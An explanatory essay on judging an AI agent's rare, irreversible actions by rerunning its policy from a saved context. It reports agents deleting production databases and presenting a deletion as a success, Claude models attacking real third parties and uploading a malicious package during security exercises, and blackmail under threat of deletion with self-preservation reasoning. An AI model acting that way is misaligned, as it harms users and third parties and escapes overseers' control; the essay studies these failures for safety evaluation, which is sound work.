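# Judging an AI's rare, irreversible actions by rerunning its policy in simulation

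## One action and the policy behind it

An AI agent is an AI system with tools, which are commands that let it run code, move files, send messages or call other companies' services. Most actions agents take with these tools can be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls sampled from customers' traffic. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. That is still about 8,000 calls, though some may have been made in tests.

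In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that it wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. In April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, another coding agent deleted the software company PocketOS's production database and its backups in a single call to a cloud provider. Neither event shows whether the same agent would do the same thing again in the same situation.

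In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to free up space on its file storage, most of which is taken up by a folder of old customer records. The agent has a tool that accepts a folder and a mode. The "archive" mode compresses the records and moves them to cheaper storage, while the "delete" mode permanently erases them and their backups. Either mode would free the space, and the agent picks "delete".

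*AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, reports a similar case from testing. The instruction grew from archiving a single file to permanently deleting every file and folder in a documents directory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash carried it out without asking for confirmation, deleted the archive folder it had just created, and presented the outcome as a success. Gemini had been instructed to delete the files, but nobody told the storage agent to delete anything. The storage agent made that choice itself, and chance plays a part in how agents choose.

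### How an agent arrives at an action

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and converts the scores into probabilities. A random draw then picks the next token. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write this as

$$y_\ell \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_{1:\ell-1}),$$

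where $x$ is the input and $y_{1:\ell-1}$ are the tokens already written. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose the storage agent is about to fill in the mode, and at temperature 1 "archive" has probability 80% and "delete" 20%. Halving the temperature squares the odds of "delete", from 1:4 to 1:16, so its probability drops to about 6%. The probability therefore depends on settings such as temperature as well as on the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training).

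A tool call is more text of the same kind. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes the standard loop, in which the model receives its standing instructions and the user's task, then responds with a structured call that names a tool and its arguments. The surrounding program executes the call and returns the result, and the model either calls another tool or gives its final answer. Everything the model writes and every result it receives is added to the context, the text on which it conditions its next token, so a chance difference in early wording can shift every later probability.

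This is why the 20% above is not the chance that the storage agent deletes the records on a given night. Say that in nine runs out of ten it first looks up the company's retention rules, and that having read them it deletes with probability 1%. In the remaining tenth it skips the rules and deletes with probability 20%. Over whole runs the probability of deletion is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.029,$$

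or 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the deletions come from the runs that skipped the rules. Real agents have vastly more branches than two, but the arithmetic is the same sum over paths.

In reinforcement learning, a model's *policy* is the rule, fixed by its weights and settings, that assigns a probability to each possible next action in each context. A *rollout* is one complete run of the policy from a chosen starting point. The company saw one rollout that night but would like to know about the policy.

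### Why one rollout says little

Rollouts vary enough to matter in practice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 rollouts of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks, repeating each task ten times under each configuration. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median pair of rollouts at temperature 1 diverged by the fifth token. With one of the two programs that connected it to its tools, the same model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. It therefore had both successes and failures on about 37% of tasks, where a single run could have shown either result.

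Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always pick the top-scoring token, does not remove the problem. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests still sometimes change the result. Bjarnason and colleagues trace two rollouts at temperature zero whose first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one continued with a remark about searching for a piece of code and the other with a remark about checking the source. In the first rollout, the agent then searched within a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

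Some kinds of variation are more worrying than others. Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office-type tasks and found that they mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical sequences). The arguments they passed to the tools overlapped less (0.69), especially when the request was ambiguous (0.52). Variation in the arguments did not predict whether a task succeeded, since much of it was a differently phrased search or a differently formatted date. That is reassuring for calendar entries but much less so for the storage agent, because its request is ambiguous and archiving and erasing differ by one argument in one call.

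A single observed deletion gives only a rough idea of how often the policy deletes. The only rate it rules out is zero. A deletion is 25 times as probable if the policy deletes in 50% of rollouts as if it deletes in 2%, but only 2.5 times as probable at 50% as at 20%. A night on which the agent archives the records distinguishes 50% from 2% less well, because archiving has a probability of 50% at the first rate and 98% at the second, a factor of about two.

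Selection weakens the evidence further, because people hear about the deletions and not the uneventful runs. If ten thousand companies each run the agent once and the policy deletes once in ten thousand rollouts, the expected number of deletions is one. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that a failure probability of one in a billion can still produce many failures when a billion users run agents continuously. A reported disaster could therefore come from a reckless policy or from a very careful one that many people use.

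Good behaviour can mislead in the same way. One of Anthropic's research models broke off a cyberattack when it realised that the target was real. Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript and concluded that the stop may have been luck.

### Irreversible actions and target actions

An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense. The definition includes that qualifier because reversibility comes in degrees. *POLAR* (2026), a method for preventing risky tool calls, scores how far other actions can reverse a given one. An action with an exact inverse gets the full score, and one that a later action can only compensate for gets part of it. An action that is reversible within a limit keeps its score while the limit holds, then drops to zero. An action that permanently uses up a resource or has side effects outside the system scores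 zero from the start. If the company's storage kept erased files in a recycle bin for thirty days, "delete" would be reversible during that time and irreversible afterwards.

Many irreversible actions are mundane. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office for an online retailer and classed refunds, cancellations, e-mails and inventory adjustments as irreversible. But a firm can sometimes recover a refund, so whether an action counts as irreversible depends on who pays to reverse it and how much.

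The *target action* is the harmful action whose probability someone wants to estimate. It needs a definition precise enough that a person or a program can look at a finished rollout and say whether it occurred. For the storage agent, "the agent is careless with data" will not do, while "the agent calls the tool on the customer-records folder with the mode set to delete" will. Yang and colleagues express this as a function $\Phi$ that equals 1 for a rollout $y$ containing the event and 0 for any other. The quantity to estimate is then

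$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\Phi(y)\right],$$

the share of all possible rollouts from the input $x$, weighted by their probability, in which the event happens. In the storage example $\mu$ is 0.029.

Irreversibility matters because engineers ordinarily find safety problems by releasing software, seeing what breaks, restoring the previous state and fixing the fault. Over time, the failure rate comes down. That works for a chatbot because, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes, a user can correct or discard a wrong answer without anything outside the conversation having changed. An agent's mistake persists, and an early one can determine which corrections remain possible later. For the storage agent, the first failure in real use is already the loss that testing was meant to prevent, and the company could use what it learned only to protect other records.

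### Returning to the moment of choice

If a human clerk shreds the wrong files, colleagues can ask why and look at the clerk's history, but they can do little else. They cannot repeat that evening hundreds of times, with the clerk having the same memories and no knowledge of what followed, to see what the clerk does each time.

If somebody kept the text of a model's context at the moment of choice, along with the weights and settings, they can start the same policy from the same place with fresh random numbers. Simulated tools can replace the real ones, so that a deletion erases nothing. The proposal is to do this many times and count how often the model takes the target action. A single irreversible act can then be treated as one draw from a distribution that anyone with access can sample. (Philosophers have long disputed whether it makes sense to attach a probability to an event that happens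 only once.) *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) similarly argues that a model that reasons in text before answering defines a distribution over many possible chains of reasoning, so studying a single chain is inadequate for working out what caused a decision.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the situation behind the Replit deletion offline as a bug-fixing task under a code freeze, in which the project's tests used the production database. Agents built on current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions. This result makes it hard to dismiss the original deletion as an extremely rare fluke, but it does not measure the policy that was running in July 2025, since the models are newer and the setting is a reconstruction from published accounts.

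### Three questions to keep apart

A measured rate is easy to mistake for a measure of danger. Danger also depends on how often the policy meets such a context and on what the action costs when it happens. If $f(c)$ is the number of times a year that context $c$ arises, $P(a \mid c)$ the probability that the policy takes the target action there, and $h(c)$ the average harm when it does, the expected harm per year is

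$$\sum_c f(c)\, P(a \mid c)\, h(c).$$

Rerunning the policy from one context estimates one value of $P(a \mid c)$ and nothing else in the sum.

**How often does the policy take the action in this context?** The answer depends on both the policy and the context, and small changes in the context can change it a lot. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 faces deletion and can resort to blackmail. Removing one instruction, which told the model to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals, cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. Wang and colleagues found a similar dependence in the Replit case. When the tests used a temporary database instead, all 15 sessions left the production rows intact. None of these figures should be quoted as "the rate" of a model, because each applies only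 to the context tested.

How many deletions to expect in real use depends on how often the company sends the storage agent on this errand, which the reruns don't measure. At a rate of 2.9% per errand, the agent would make roughly one deletion a year if sent 35 times a year, and one in about 35 years if sent annually. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog cautions that its own frequency estimates come from a search for interesting failures, often in scenarios tailored to the models under test. How much such a finding should change anyone's view of the risk in real use depends partly on whether a similar setup could plausibly arise there.

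The harm a deletion causes depends partly on whether the data can be restored. The same call with the same argument may erase the only copy of records the company is legally required to keep, or data that an off-site backup can restore by the afternoon. The PocketOS deletion was so serious partly because one call deleted both the database and its backups. A rollout with stand-in tools records that the agent issued the command. To learn what the command would have destroyed, somebody has to check where the copies are and whether they can be restored.

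## Rerunning a decision from the moment before it was made

To rerun the storage agent's decision, the company needs the exact context in which the model chose "delete". *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for finding the step where an agent's run went wrong, and lists the contents of such a context as the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the full message history.

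A rerun needs a saved copy of the model's context at the moment it acted, which can differ from the complete log of the run. When a long run outgrows the context, the surrounding program replaces older text with a summary, and the model continues from that. In one incident that Anthropic investigated, the model had almost stopped acknowledging, when asked, that its actions might do real harm. Right after one of these replacements, it acknowledged this in about 40% of its answers. A rerun from the full log would therefore have started from a different state than the one that produced the action.

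The reruns also have to use the same sampling settings as the original run. Macar and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0.7 with a "top-p" of 0.95, a common setting that limits the sampler to the fewest most likely tokens needed to cover 95% of the probability. If "archive" had a probability of 97% and "delete" had the other 3%, this sampler would never draw "delete", however often the company reran the decision. Without the cut-off, the model would delete in 3% of reruns.

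The company next chooses a cut point, the point in the original run where the reruns begin. Everything before it is the *prefix*, which stays fixed, and *resampling* means generating new continuations from that prefix with fresh random numbers. Suppose that on the night in question the storage agent skipped the retention rules. If the company cuts before that step, 2.9% of reruns end in deletion. If it cuts just after, 20% do, and if it cuts after the word "delete", all of them do. Each figure is correct for its prefix, but an investigator who starts from a disaster takes prefixes from a run that went badly, so later cuts will tend to give higher rates.

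The earliest point from which a decision can be rerun is the start of the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave to the model Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. That rate measures how often the model went from the initial instructions to causing harm, so the total includes runs that never came near harm.

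The model continues from the cut point for a set number of steps, with simulated tools responding to its calls. A grader then decides whether each rollout contains the target action. Canale and Soulis use a program that compares the final state of their simulated shop with the correct one, including refund amounts to the cent. Anthropic mostly used language models as graders, and is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any absolute rate, because an error in the grader's threshold affects both conditions alike. The fraction of rollouts containing the target action means little unless it is reported with the cut point, the number of steps and the grader.

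### What to hold fixed

When the context is held exactly fixed, only the random numbers vary between reruns, so the resulting rate applies only to that context, including its file names and date. At temperature zero, almost nothing varies. The storage agent that favours "archive" by 80% to 20% would archive every time, and one that favoured "delete" by 51% to 49% would delete every time, apart from small numerical differences between runs on shared servers. Shah's tool reports how often a replay reproduces the original action instead of assuming that it will. A model running locally on one request at a time, with a fixed seed, did replay exactly. A thousand harmless reruns at temperature zero therefore provide little more evidence than one, and renaming a folder might reverse the result.

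The company could instead keep the scenario and change its details, with different folder names, dates and wordings of the request. The rate is then an average over versions, and it says more about next month's errand. Suppose there are $m$ versions with $n$ reruns each, the true rate varies between versions with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $v$ is the average variance of a single rerun within a version. The variance of the estimated average is

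$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{v}{mn}.$$

Rerunning each version more times shrinks only the second term. If $\sigma$ is 10 percentage points, eight versions leave a standard error of at least 3.5 points, even with a million reruns of each. Anthropic faced the same limit when it questioned Mythos 5 at many points in one transcript, and noted that more samples from the same points would add little precision.

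How often a model makes a given choice can differ substantially between contexts. Macar and colleagues asked the small model Qwen3-8B a hundred times per prompt whether to interview a job candidate. On eight prompts chosen because the answers varied, it said yes 46.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points between prompts.

A still wider choice is to fix only the kind of task, such as "free up storage space", and vary the systems, companies and instructions. Anthropic's later simulated versions of its incidents do this. The resulting rate is the most relevant to whether the company should use the agent at all, but it depends heavily on who draws up the list of tasks, and it can hide a single context in which the agent nearly always deletes.

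In Canale and Soulis's data, some failures looked stable when the agent restarted the task but not when it resumed from just before the decision. They called a failure systematic if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, then replayed each such run five times from just before its first irreversible action. In 16 of the 78 systematic failures, the agent succeeded in two or more of the five replays. Three of the failures came from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, which succeeded in 60%, 80% and 80% of the replays. Bad luck accounts for some of this, because three attempts are few. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of failing its first attempt and at least one of the next two.

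### A stop that rarely happened again

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) applies resampling to real incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

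The research model that broke off its attack had lost its assigned target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target, reached the public internet and spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether what it had found was real. It decided it was inside a sealed replica and broke into a neighbouring system owned by a third party. At its 1,238th action, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

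Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten actions. The model stopped in 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic then repeated the reruns, either changing the context or prefilling the model's reasoning, which means writing an opening sentence for the model to continue from.

| Change at the cut point | Reruns that stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details altered to look fake | 0% |
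| Prefilled reasoning, neutral | 14% |
| Prefilled reasoning stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Prefilled reasoning stating that the situation is real | 100% |

The model reliably stopped once its reasoning stated that the target was real, but the 100% doesn't measure how often it would reach that conclusion by itself, which it seldom did. When Anthropic replayed the earlier stretch in which the model tested its surroundings, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Changing the instructions was more effective. When they allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its target.

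Mythos 5 responded differently to evidence that its target was real. During its exercise, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, while repeatedly stating that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic reran five turns from action 58, when the model was still exploring what it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. The researchers added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate details, to the preceding tool output. At action 67, this raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. At action 58, it acted outside the exercise in 74% to 89% of reruns, whatever the evidence.

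Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and in 22% of those reruns Mythos 5 then looked for a simulated way to upload the package. The reruns are strong evidence against the view, reasonable from the transcript alone, that Mythos 5 would have held back if the signs had been clearer.

Anthropic used the same technique to test whether Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, which shared its name with the fictional target, depended on evidence that the company was real or on whether access was authorised. The model had already described the company as real, so the researchers suspected that authorisation mattered more. Adding a registration record that showed the business was years old barely changed the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's systems, which was 67% with the record and 69% without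 it. A banner forbidding access cut the share to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

Anthropic states two limits on these figures. First, in reruns of more than one turn, another Claude model invented the tool outputs, which may not resemble what the real systems would have returned. Second, the prefix already contained harmful conduct. By action 1,238, the research model had been working on its neighbours' systems for more than 400 actions. The 5.5% is therefore the chance of stopping given that history, and it doesn't measure how often the policy would have begun the attack.

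Deleting the source of an influence from a transcript does not delete its effects on what the model wrote afterwards. An experiment by Macar and colleagues suggests how a prefix can carry that influence. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence.

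Reruns are also harder to interpret when another model produced the prefix. Anthropic gave eight other models the research model's transcript up to the moment of the stop. Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of reruns, Mythos 5 in under 1%, and the rest never did. But none of them had taken the preceding 1,237 actions, and a more cautious model might never have reached that point. Anthropic warns that such reruns don't reliably indicate how likely a newer model is to behave this way.

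Anthropic was also investigating its own models. It signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation with access to staff and transcripts, initially for eight weeks. Almost three months later there was still no public sign of a report on the incidents. METR's later publications on Anthropic cover other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on an August document, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covers how much AI speeds up research at the company.

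The closest thing to an outside check is AISI's reconstruction of its own incident in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. That fits Anthropic's finding that the model's remarks about reality did not match its actions, but it does not check the 5.5% figure, which is for a different model.

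### Whether one decision predicts the next

A 5.5% chance of stopping within ten actions sounds like a model that hardly ever stops. Over a long run that depends on how its decisions relate to each other. If every block of ten actions carries an independent 5.5% chance, the probability that the model is still going after $n$ blocks is

$$(1 - 0.055)^n,$$

which is 0.51 at $n = 12$. About half of runs would stop within 120 actions, and almost all of them eventually. At the other extreme, something in the first few sentences might settle the matter for good. Then 5.5% of runs stop at once and the other 94.5% never do.

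Intermediate cases lie closer to the pessimistic end than one might expect. If each run has its own chance $q$ of stopping per block, averaging 5.5% across runs, the probability that a run is still going after $n$ blocks is the average of $(1-q)^n$. This is at least $(1-0.055)^n$, because the function is convex in $q$. If $q$ is 11% for half of the runs and zero for the other half, 38% of runs have stopped after 12 blocks, and the total can never pass 50%.

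Anthropic raises this problem and is unsure which possibility is more likely. Some of its other results point towards dependence. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came last in the context, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. When one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in 55%, with two turns in 45% and with three in 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. If a model's recent actions make similar actions more likely, a run that has continued past one chance to stop is less likely to stop at the next. New evidence could have the opposite effect, as it did when the research model came across the company's name.

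Longer reruns could help show whether blocks are independent or the first block determines the outcome. Out of 1,000 reruns, about 55 should stop in the first block. Of the remaining 945, about 52 should stop in the second block if blocks are independent, and none should if the first block determines the outcome. However, longer reruns rely on more invented tool output.

The same arithmetic applies to committing a harmful act. An agent with a 0.1% chance of issuing a disastrous command at each of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of issuing at least one if the steps are independent. If the steps are perfectly correlated, so that the agent issues such a command at every step or at none, the chance for the whole run stays at 0.1%. Evaluators can't extrapolate a rate measured over ten actions to a day's work without knowing which case is closer to the truth.

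### Stated reasons

Models that reason in text usually give reasons for what they do, but those reasons may not be what caused the action. Macar and colleagues tested this in a scenario where a model can resort to blackmail. For each of four models, they collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail, cut each trace before every sentence, and generated 100 continuations from each cut. A language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

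To measure how much a sentence mattered, they compared the distribution of outcomes with the sentence present, $p$, with the distribution after replacing it by something different in meaning, $p'$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_i p'_i \ln \frac{p'_i}{p_i},$$

which is zero when the two are identical. A model often puts a deleted idea back a few sentences later, though, in which case the comparison understates the idea's importance. So they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the whole trace, and counted the attempts this took as the sentence's resilience.

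Declarations of self-preservation, such as that the model's survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations, were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts. Removing them had little effect, with divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003. (For a yes-or-no outcome near even odds, 0.003 is a shift of about four percentage points.) Sentences that laid out a plan, such as sending an e-mail with a threat to expose an affair, had larger effects. The paper concludes that the declarations are closer to rationalisations than to causes. But the experiment tests only the written sentences, and a tendency towards self-preservation in the model's weights could affect the plan without the model ever writing it down.

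In the same experiments, Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten or borrowed from other traces barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Inserted text often reads as out of place, and the model ignores or overrides it. A handwritten edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the idea doesn't matter. Anthropic's prefills did have an effect, so they avoid that problem, but they still inserted words that the model may seldom have produced itself.

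### Crediting a change with the difference it made

If the company adds a warning to the folder and 90% of reruns archive the records, the warning may deserve little of the credit, since many of those reruns would have archived them anyway. Canale and Soulis deal with this by using a paired placebo. In their benchmark, ReplayRCA, one model reads another agent's failed run, names a step $t$ and proposes a single replacement action $a'$. A program restores the simulated shop to its state before that step, checking that every recorded tool result comes out identical, and executes the replacement. The original agent then carries on alone, five times over. For the placebo, the program does exactly the same with the agent's original action $a_t$. The score is

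$$\hat{\rho}(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t),$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it does not.

In one run, the agent had failed to send a customer a complete e-mail about compensation. Seven models proposed a corrected e-mail at step 43 that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the placebo, so the score was +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed a different refund at step 42, after which the agent failed all five times. Replaying the original action at that step had led to success three times out of five, so the score was −60. With only five continuations for each action, these scores are coarse, and Canale and Soulis rely on averages over 62 runs.

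The placebo matters because failed runs often recover by themselves. Replaying the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step of a failed run led to success 27.7% of the time. The same runs recovered in only 3.5% of replays from just before the first irreversible action, partly because Canale and Soulis had kept only runs that seldom recovered there. Anthropic used a neutral prefill as a similar control. Telling the research model that the situation was real raised its rate of stopping by 94.5 points compared with the untouched transcript, and by 86 points compared with a neutral prefill.

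Shah's tool is used to find the step that decided the outcome. It represents a run as a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its causes and random noise. Investigators can set one variable and recompute everything downstream. They can force an action, replace a tool result, edit the context or swap the model. They can also leave the setup unchanged and resample the action from the same policy, which shows how much the outcome depended on chance at that step.

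Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, so a harmless first step can look important only because the agent gets another try at a crucial third step. Shah's rule is to take the latest step where redrawing still makes a detectable difference, and to treat the outcome as committed after that. For a support agent that falls for a planted instruction to issue a refund, this is the step where it decides to refund, one step before it issues the command. For the storage agent, it is the step where it chooses the mode.

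Sometimes no single step is responsible. Suppose a failure needs two steps to go wrong, and each goes wrong in 30% of redraws. With both redrawn, the failure occurs 9% of the time, with one held at its actual bad value 30%, and with both held 100%. Shah divides the blame by Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over the orders in which one could fix the steps:

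$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)\right] = 0.455 \text{ each}.$$

The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 on an artificial case with this known answer. Shah has validated it only on such constructed cases, where its estimates can at least be checked against a right answer.

### How often, and whether this run would have differed

All these methods estimate how often something happens. After an accident, people often ask a narrower question, such as whether the agent would have kept the records that night if the folder had carried a warning. In a structural causal model, the action is $a = f(s, u)$, where $s$ is the context and $u$ is the noise. A rerun draws a new $u$, whereas a strict counterfactual keeps the $u$ of the actual run, changes $s$ and computes the resulting action. If $s$ also stays the same, the answer is trivial, because the same inputs produce the same deletion.

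Suppose the agent deletes the records with probability 20% without the warning and 5% with it, and that it has deleted them in a run without the warning. If the decision is rerun many times with the warning added, the agent will delete them in about 5% of the reruns. The strict counterfactual is the probability that the original run would have ended in deletion even with the warning. To calculate it, let $u$ be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and suppose the agent deletes when $u$ is below 0.20 without the warning and below 0.05 with it. Since the agent did delete the records, $u$ was below 0.20. A quarter of that range lies below 0.05, so the probability is 25%.

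Now suppose the mechanism is the same without the warning, but with the warning the agent deletes when $u$ is above 0.95. The rates are still 20% and 5%, but the probability that this run would have deleted is zero. Reruns would look the same under both mechanisms no matter how many we ran, so we cannot answer the question from reruns alone.

The second mechanism is odd, because some runs that archived the records without a warning would have deleted them with one. An assumption about how tokens are sampled can rule this out. One way to sample a token is to divide each token's score by the temperature, add independent Gumbel noise to each result, and pick the token with the highest total. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. If the same noise is reused in the changed context, a choice can switch only to an option that has become more likely relative to the original choice. In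 2019, Oberst and Sontag proposed this construction for counterfactual questions. In the storage example it gives 25%.

With software, the company could also record the actual random numbers. But the answer would then depend on details of the sampler, such as the order in which it lists the tokens, that don't affect how often the agent deletes anything. And once the changed context changes one word of the output, the later random numbers apply to different sentences. Shah notes that isolating a step's direct effect would require common random numbers across branches, but doesn't attempt this because it is hard when the contexts diverge. A rerun rate depends only on the probabilities, so the company can estimate it without recording or matching random numbers.

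## What a given number of harmless runs can show

The simplest way to estimate the rate is to run the unmodified policy $N$ times from the chosen starting point, count the runs that contain the target action, and divide by $N$. This method, called *direct sampling* or naive Monte Carlo, requires no access to the model's internals and no theory of why the agent deletes things. However, it needs many runs when the action is rare.

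### The error of a count

Let $p$ be the true probability of the target action. Each run adds 1 to the count with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, which has variance $p(1-p)$. If the runs are independent, the average of $N$ of them has variance $p(1-p)/N$. The square root of that is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. For a rare action the useful figure is the standard error as a fraction of the rate itself:

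$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}.$$

When $p$ is small, the numerator is close to 1. Since $Np$ is the expected number of target actions, the relative error is about one over the square root of that number. Four deletions in a million runs therefore give an estimate of the deletion rate with about the same relative error as four in a hundred runs.

The storage agent deletes the records in 2.9% of runs, so 1,000 runs should produce about 29 deletions. The relative error is 18%, so the estimate would typically fall between 2.4% and 3.4%. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the same 1,000 runs would almost certainly contain no deletions, and the company would need about three million runs for the same relative precision. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, say that measuring an event that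 rare takes around a million samples. A million samples would yield ten events on average, with a relative error of 32%.

| Rate | Runs for a 10% relative error, if this is the true rate | Harmless runs for a 95% upper bound at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million | 3 million |

The last column is much cheaper because it answers an easier question, whether the rate is below some level.

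### When the action never appears

If none of the runs contains a deletion, the estimated rate is zero. Putting zero into the formula for the standard error gives zero again, as if the company now knew the rate exactly. It is better to ask how high the rate could be before so many harmless runs in a row became surprising. The probability of $N$ harmless runs is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

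$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 150 harmless runs the 95% upper bound is about 2%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million harmless runs. One deletion among the runs raises the bound from $3/N$ to about $4.7/N$, so the company would need almost 60% more runs to get back to where it was.

The 95% describes the test. If the true rate of harmful runs were above 2%, all 150 runs would be harmless less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 2%. That is a claim about the agent, and it needs further assumptions.

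If the company sends the agent on this errand 35 times a year, a 2% bound still allows a deletion about every 17 months. To claim that deletions happen less than once in a thousand years, the company would need a bound of one in 35,000, which requires 105,000 harmless runs.

The guarantee weakens if the company keeps changing the agent until it passes. Suppose it tries ten versions of the agent's instructions, none of which changes the true deletion rate of 2%. Each version has about a 5% chance of getting through 150 runs without a deletion, so the chance that at least one does is 39%. If the company then reports only the version that passed, its 150 clean runs are much weaker evidence than they appear. The company should test that version again with new runs.

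### Beliefs before the test

A Bayesian analysis does yield a probability that the rate is below 2%, but it has to start from a prior, a distribution over possible rates that describes what the assessor believed before testing. If the prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after $N$ harmless runs

$$P(p \le b) = 1 - (1-b)^{N+1},$$

which is the rule of three again with one extra run. A uniform prior isn't the only way to express ignorance, though. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, and after 150 harmless runs it puts the 95% bound at about 1.3% instead of 2%.

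The uniform prior also gives a prediction. After $N$ harmless runs, the probability that the next $M$ will be harmless too is

$$\frac{N+1}{N+M+1}.$$

After 150 harmless runs, the storage agent has a 19% chance of deleting the records at least once in its first 35 errands. Its chance of completing 151 errands without deleting them is exactly one half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for software running continuously. After $t_0$ hours without failure, and with no other knowledge, the odds of another $t_0$ hours without failure are even, so this kind of testing supports confidence over a future about as long as the test.

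Any claim stronger than the runs support depends on the prior. Suppose two assessors agree that the agent is either careful, with a deletion rate of one in a million, or reckless, with a rate of one in a hundred. Before the test, one thinks the agent is 10% likely to be reckless and the other thinks 90%. After 150 harmless runs, these probabilities fall to 2.4% and 67%. A thousand harmless runs would settle the disagreement, because a reckless agent would almost never complete that many without a deletion. But if "reckless" meant a rate of one in 100,000, a thousand harmless runs would barely change either assessor's estimate. In general, $N$ harmless runs can overrule a prior about rates well above $1/N$ but have little effect on one about rates well below it.

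Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants to conclude, from 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. Under one prior that would justify this conclusion, the person already put the chance at 46% before the test began, and under another at 49.9%, so the test added almost nothing.

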